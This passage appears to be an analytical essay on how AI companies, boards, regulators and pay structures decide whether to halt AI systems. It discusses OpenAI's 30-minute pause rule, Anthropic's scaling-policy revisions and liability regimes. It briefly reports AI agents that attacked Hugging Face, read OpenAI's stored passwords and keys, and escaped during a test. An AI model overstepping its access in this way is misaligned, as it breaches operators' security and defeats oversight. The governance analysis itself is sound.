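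Holding people to account for their projects can backfire. In the experiment reported in *Choice, Accountability, and Effortful Processing in Escalation Situations*, participants made repeated decisions after bad news. Having chosen the course of action and also having to account for it led them to escalate their commitment at later stages. An operator that makes an executive answerable for an AI system may therefore give that executive a reason to defend it for longer. This is a reason to ask how the executive reached each decision, as Simonson and Staw recommend, and not only whether the system succeeded.

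### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a stopping rule for its own staff after the attack on Hugging Face. In the system it described in August 2026, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

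The August rule reverses the burden of proof. Before the attack, on-call staff could advise against stopping a hacking test because the agents' suspicious behaviour might have been part of it. Now, after an alert of this kind, staff would have to show that the behaviour was part of the test to keep it running. The rule also gives engineers less to lose personally by pausing an expensive run, because they are following instructions and don't have to defend their own judgment.

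On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have left the agents about five hours less to read OpenAI's stored passwords and keys.

Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic and reported that Anthropic had built a similar tool. But OpenAI describes people carrying out the pause, so it can still fail for human reasons. The alert goes to three teams, and OpenAI does not specify in its statement whether one team can pause a run if the others object. Each team may wait for another to act, and the research team may want its run to continue. Staff who have cleared dozens of false alarms may also assume that the next alarm is false.

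The rule covers training by reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers any use of tools. OpenAI had previously mainly monitored the work it considered most dangerous, which left some evaluations out. The escape of 20 September was an early test of the new system, but outsiders can't tell whether staff met the deadline without the times of the alert and the pause.

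Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each task separately before letting it resume. This keeps each task off until someone has checked it, whereas a pause with a fixed end date can expire before anyone has repaired the fault.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can withdraw a stopping rule when following it begins to look too expensive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as the company's models became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, but it dropped this promise on 24 February 2026.

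Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The second was that American politics had shifted from regulation towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that Anthropic doubted one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

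Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any stopping rule has this weakness if the people who want to continue also decide whether the system has reached the limit.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and they doubt that a published report admitting unacceptable risk would cause the same alarm. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises. However, they had already thought a pause unlikely, and a footnote in the old policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards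 if competitors did not have similar ones. On balance, they prefer honesty about these limits to a promise that the company would not keep.

According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. If a company keeps its freedom to decide later, the people making the decision may by then have strong reasons to continue.

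Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. The promises cover models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will** | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
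| **All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments** | Delay as needed until it reduces risk at least as much as they do |
| **Any other situation** | "Strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer |

These promises make the most sense when a rival's system could cause the same disaster. When the harm comes from Anthropic's own system and falls mainly on Anthropic, competitors' safeguards matter much less. The policy leaves Anthropic free to stop in that case, and the company halted some evaluations and training in August, six months after dropping its general promise.

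OpenAI's slowdown that month is better evidence that a written threshold can lead to a halt, because the company acted on preliminary evidence even though it had an incentive to wait for certainty. But the scandal over the attack on Hugging Face may have influenced the company as much as the threshold did.

A company can also keep a rule but change the threshold that triggers it. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and two of those revisions changed how it would decide that AI had automated AI research. It said this point had proved difficult to define, which is plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient.

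### Who may stop the system

A rule also needs someone with the authority and the duty to apply it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case in which everyone had the authority. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him, and two briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the button until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Such inaction is probably rare, since Perez cites research in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. But the case shows that people may fail to stop a visible danger even when stopping it is easy.

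Anthropic has given the duty to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who uses risk assessments to decide whether to approve developing or releasing a model. This removes the temptation to wait for a colleague to act. But the officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. An officer who is too close to the company's leaders could therefore weaken both the policy and its application.

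Giving the decision to someone who did not launch the project should reduce escalation, as the 1997 experiments and the records of new chief executives suggest. An operator can't replace its chief executive whenever a system looks doubtful, but it can ask a separate reviewer to decide.

A reviewer who depends on the project team for evidence may not achieve much. Suppose the team would order 30% of necessary halts, while an outsider who saw all the evidence would order 80%. If the team withholds the decisive evidence in half of the cases where the outsider would have ordered a halt, the outsider will order only 40%. To get most of the benefit, the operator must let reviewers read the logs and question staff directly.

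*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies create a dedicated board and team to supervise the AI systems they use internally. These bodies would enforce the company's safety policies through technical monitoring and human review. The proposal draws on the rules for dangerous pathogens, chemicals and pesticides. The paper does not test whether the arrangement works.

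A company can also reorganize its reviewers. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed severe or catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

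Both accounts could describe the same change, if specialists in each field took over work that a central team used to do. Whether these specialists' careers depend on people who want to release the model matters more for a shutdown, and that is unclear from OpenAI's reply. Experience matters too, and Axios reports that several senior safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had recently left OpenAI. Their successors may be less attached to past decisions, but may also find it harder to insist on a halt.

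### A board with formal power

OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the whole company. Its directors answered to no shareholders and had no duty to increase profits, so they were legally free to put safety first. But employees threatened to resign en masse and join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

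*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes this reversal to "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who have a large stake in a company's future profits and whom the company can't do without. OpenAI and Anthropic had protected their boards from shareholders, but had also given equity to employees and suppliers with much more leverage.

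OpenAI's employees had money at stake. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began to withdraw from deals that would have let staff sell shares, and some considered valuing the company's equity at zero. A sale that went ahead in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft provided the computing power, and Altman had said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

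The chapter offers this only as a possible explanation. Employees may have supported Altman because they trusted him, or because the board explained its decision badly. The dismissal was also not an attempt to stop a particular AI system. One former director said it was meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

The episode is still relevant to shutdowns because a board that orders a halt needs people to carry it out and to restart work afterwards. Suppose a halt would be worth 100 to the organization, but losing most of its staff would do 150 of damage. A board that believes a threat of mass resignation will then back down, even though it keeps its legal power to order the halt.

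Staff can also push a company towards a halt. In August 2026, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, called the pause a positive sign. Employees' leverage is therefore an obstacle to a halt mainly when they expect to be worse off after it.

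Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, can choose three of the company's five directors. According to the chapter, stockholders can sue the trustees but are unlikely to object if the trustees allow a profitable but unsafe strategy. The trust also does little to limit the influence of employees and suppliers who own equity. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This gives the trustees better information, but not more leverage over staff.

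### Pay and liability

Regulators usually respond to corporate harm by fining the firm. Polinsky and Shavell explained in 1993 why this may not change an employee's behaviour. A firm that faces a fine has a reason to discipline its staff, but it often can't punish them much more harshly than by dismissing them.

Suppose a manager will receive a $100,000 bonus for keeping a system running. Running it carries a 20% chance of a disaster, after which the firm would dismiss the manager. The manager values losing the job at $300,000, so the expected loss is $60,000. This is less than the bonus, so the manager keeps the system on. Raising the firm's fine from $10 million to $100 million does not affect this calculation. A higher fine might persuade the owners to cancel the bonus, but only if they know the bonus is causing the problem. The state can affect the manager directly with personal fines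 or imprisonment.

Fines can also discourage firms from looking for trouble. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, point out that a firm that monitors its staff may prevent some violations but also produce evidence of the rest. Suppose that the fine for a violation is $10 million:

| | Chance of a violation | Chance that regulators discover it | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
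| **No monitoring** | 40% | 10% | $400,000 |
| **Monitoring, full fine** | 20% | 60% | $1.2 million |
| **Monitoring, fine reduced to $2 million** | 20% | 60% | $240,000 |

If the firm faces the full fine, monitoring triples its expected penalty even though it halves the number of violations. Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend smaller penalties for firms that monitor themselves, report what they find and cooperate. For AI operators, detailed records of what their agents do may likewise help to stop an incident but may also help a plaintiff prove it.

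Even a well-designed penalty for the firm may not persuade an executive who is paid in stock. Armour, Gordon and Min (2020), in *Taking Compliance Seriously*, argue that such executives spend too little on preventing misconduct because the expense comes now and most of the benefit comes later. Executives may also be unwilling to disclose new compliance spending, which investors might take as a sign of trouble. The paper's proposed remedy includes taking back stock-based pay after a serious failure. This would bring the executive's share of the harm closer to their share of the gain, although it may come too late to influence someone who expects to have spent the money by then.

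An AI developer could pay staff more if the company meets safety goals. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter considers share awards whose size depends on the company's safety record over three years, but it notes that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it gains great influence over pay. Some harm may also appear long after the three years, and few recruits would accept a much longer wait. If a bonus depends on having no incidents, staff can earn it by not reporting them.

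Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, every senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities since 2016. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime now also covers insurers and most other financial firms. It directly addresses diffusion of responsibility, because regulators know in advance whom to ask about each activity.

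In 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, published an evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. A large majority of firms said that the regime had improved behaviour. But firms have an interest in telling a regulator that they are responding well to its rules, and their opinions can't show whether managers stopped harmful activities sooner.

Penalties for individuals have been rare and slow. In 2023, the authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over its disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. It found he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure a supplier was ready. A manager who gives little weight to the future may not worry much about a fine of that size that comes five years after the event.

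Personal liability could also make managers too cautious. Suppose that a manager bears 1% of the harm and gain from each system, and faces an additional expected penalty for leaving a system on:

| System | Private cost of stopping (k) | Penalty needed to make the manager stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful (H = 100, G = 60)** | 1 | Above 0.6 |
| **Useful (H = 20, G = 60)** | 1 | Above 1.4 |
| **Useful (H = 20, G = 60)** | 0 | Above 0.4 |

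A penalty of 1 would make a manager with a high private cost stop the harmful system and keep the useful one, as the organization would want. But it would also make a manager with no private cost switch off the useful system. Regulators could avoid this by punishing only managers who left harmful systems on, but a regulator investigating after an accident may not be able to tell bad luck from bad judgment.

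There is little direct evidence that the British regime has led managers to abandon worthwhile projects for fear of liability. Firms have complained mainly about paperwork and delays in approving appointments, both of which the government proposed to reduce in 2025. But a manager who abandoned a project for this reason would be unlikely to complain to the regulator, so the absence of such complaints is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

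### Checks from outside

Some rules are meant to make a system stop even if nobody decides to stop it. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires American brokers to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits before they reach an exchange. It also requires each broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply.

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's program failed in 2012, and Knight became the first firm the SEC penalized for breaking it. The SEC also found Knight's annual certification defective. A binding rule therefore did not ensure that the firm had working controls. However, the case doesn't show how many other faulty programs such controls have stopped, and those stops rarely become news.

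Perez examined 40 AI laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully covers how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar, but it doesn't specify who should do so or when. Lawmakers have postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

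Perez also had two language models sort about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it but didn't, incidents with physical harm or AI agents mostly involved a lack of technical means, while the others mostly involved a lack of legal authority or suitable institutions. A stop was not possible in every incident, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that operators wrongly kept all these systems running. Reported incidents also leave out many systems that operators stopped before any harm occurred.

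According to Perez, neither Congress nor any US state has given an authority specific power to halt a dangerous AI system. The government nevertheless forced a halt on 12 June 2026, when it used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

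The government cited a known way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, that other public models had similar abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method. An outside authority can therefore stop a system quickly, whatever its managers want, but it can also stop too much. This order cut off the cybersecurity specialists for whom Anthropic had released Mythos 5.

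Several recent commitments are voluntary. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. The accord may mainly lead investors and employees to ask why a company has ignored its auditor.

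On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement that day. Evaluators who work inside a company can notice problems that the company leaves out of its published reports, and their careers need not depend on a particular model. But if the company can end the arrangement, evaluators may soften their criticism to keep their access. Perez proposes giving independent evaluators and public authorities an enforceable right to the evidence they need. He also points out that proposals to slow AI development do not establish who may stop a system that is already running.

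Evaluators can improve the evidence, but managers still have to act on it. Suppose evaluators raise the chance that someone finds a dangerous fault from 40% to 80%. If managers pause the system after half of the reports, the chance of a pause rises from 20% to 40%. If the company also had to pause the system unless it could refute the report, and it paused nine times out of ten, the chance would rise to 72%.
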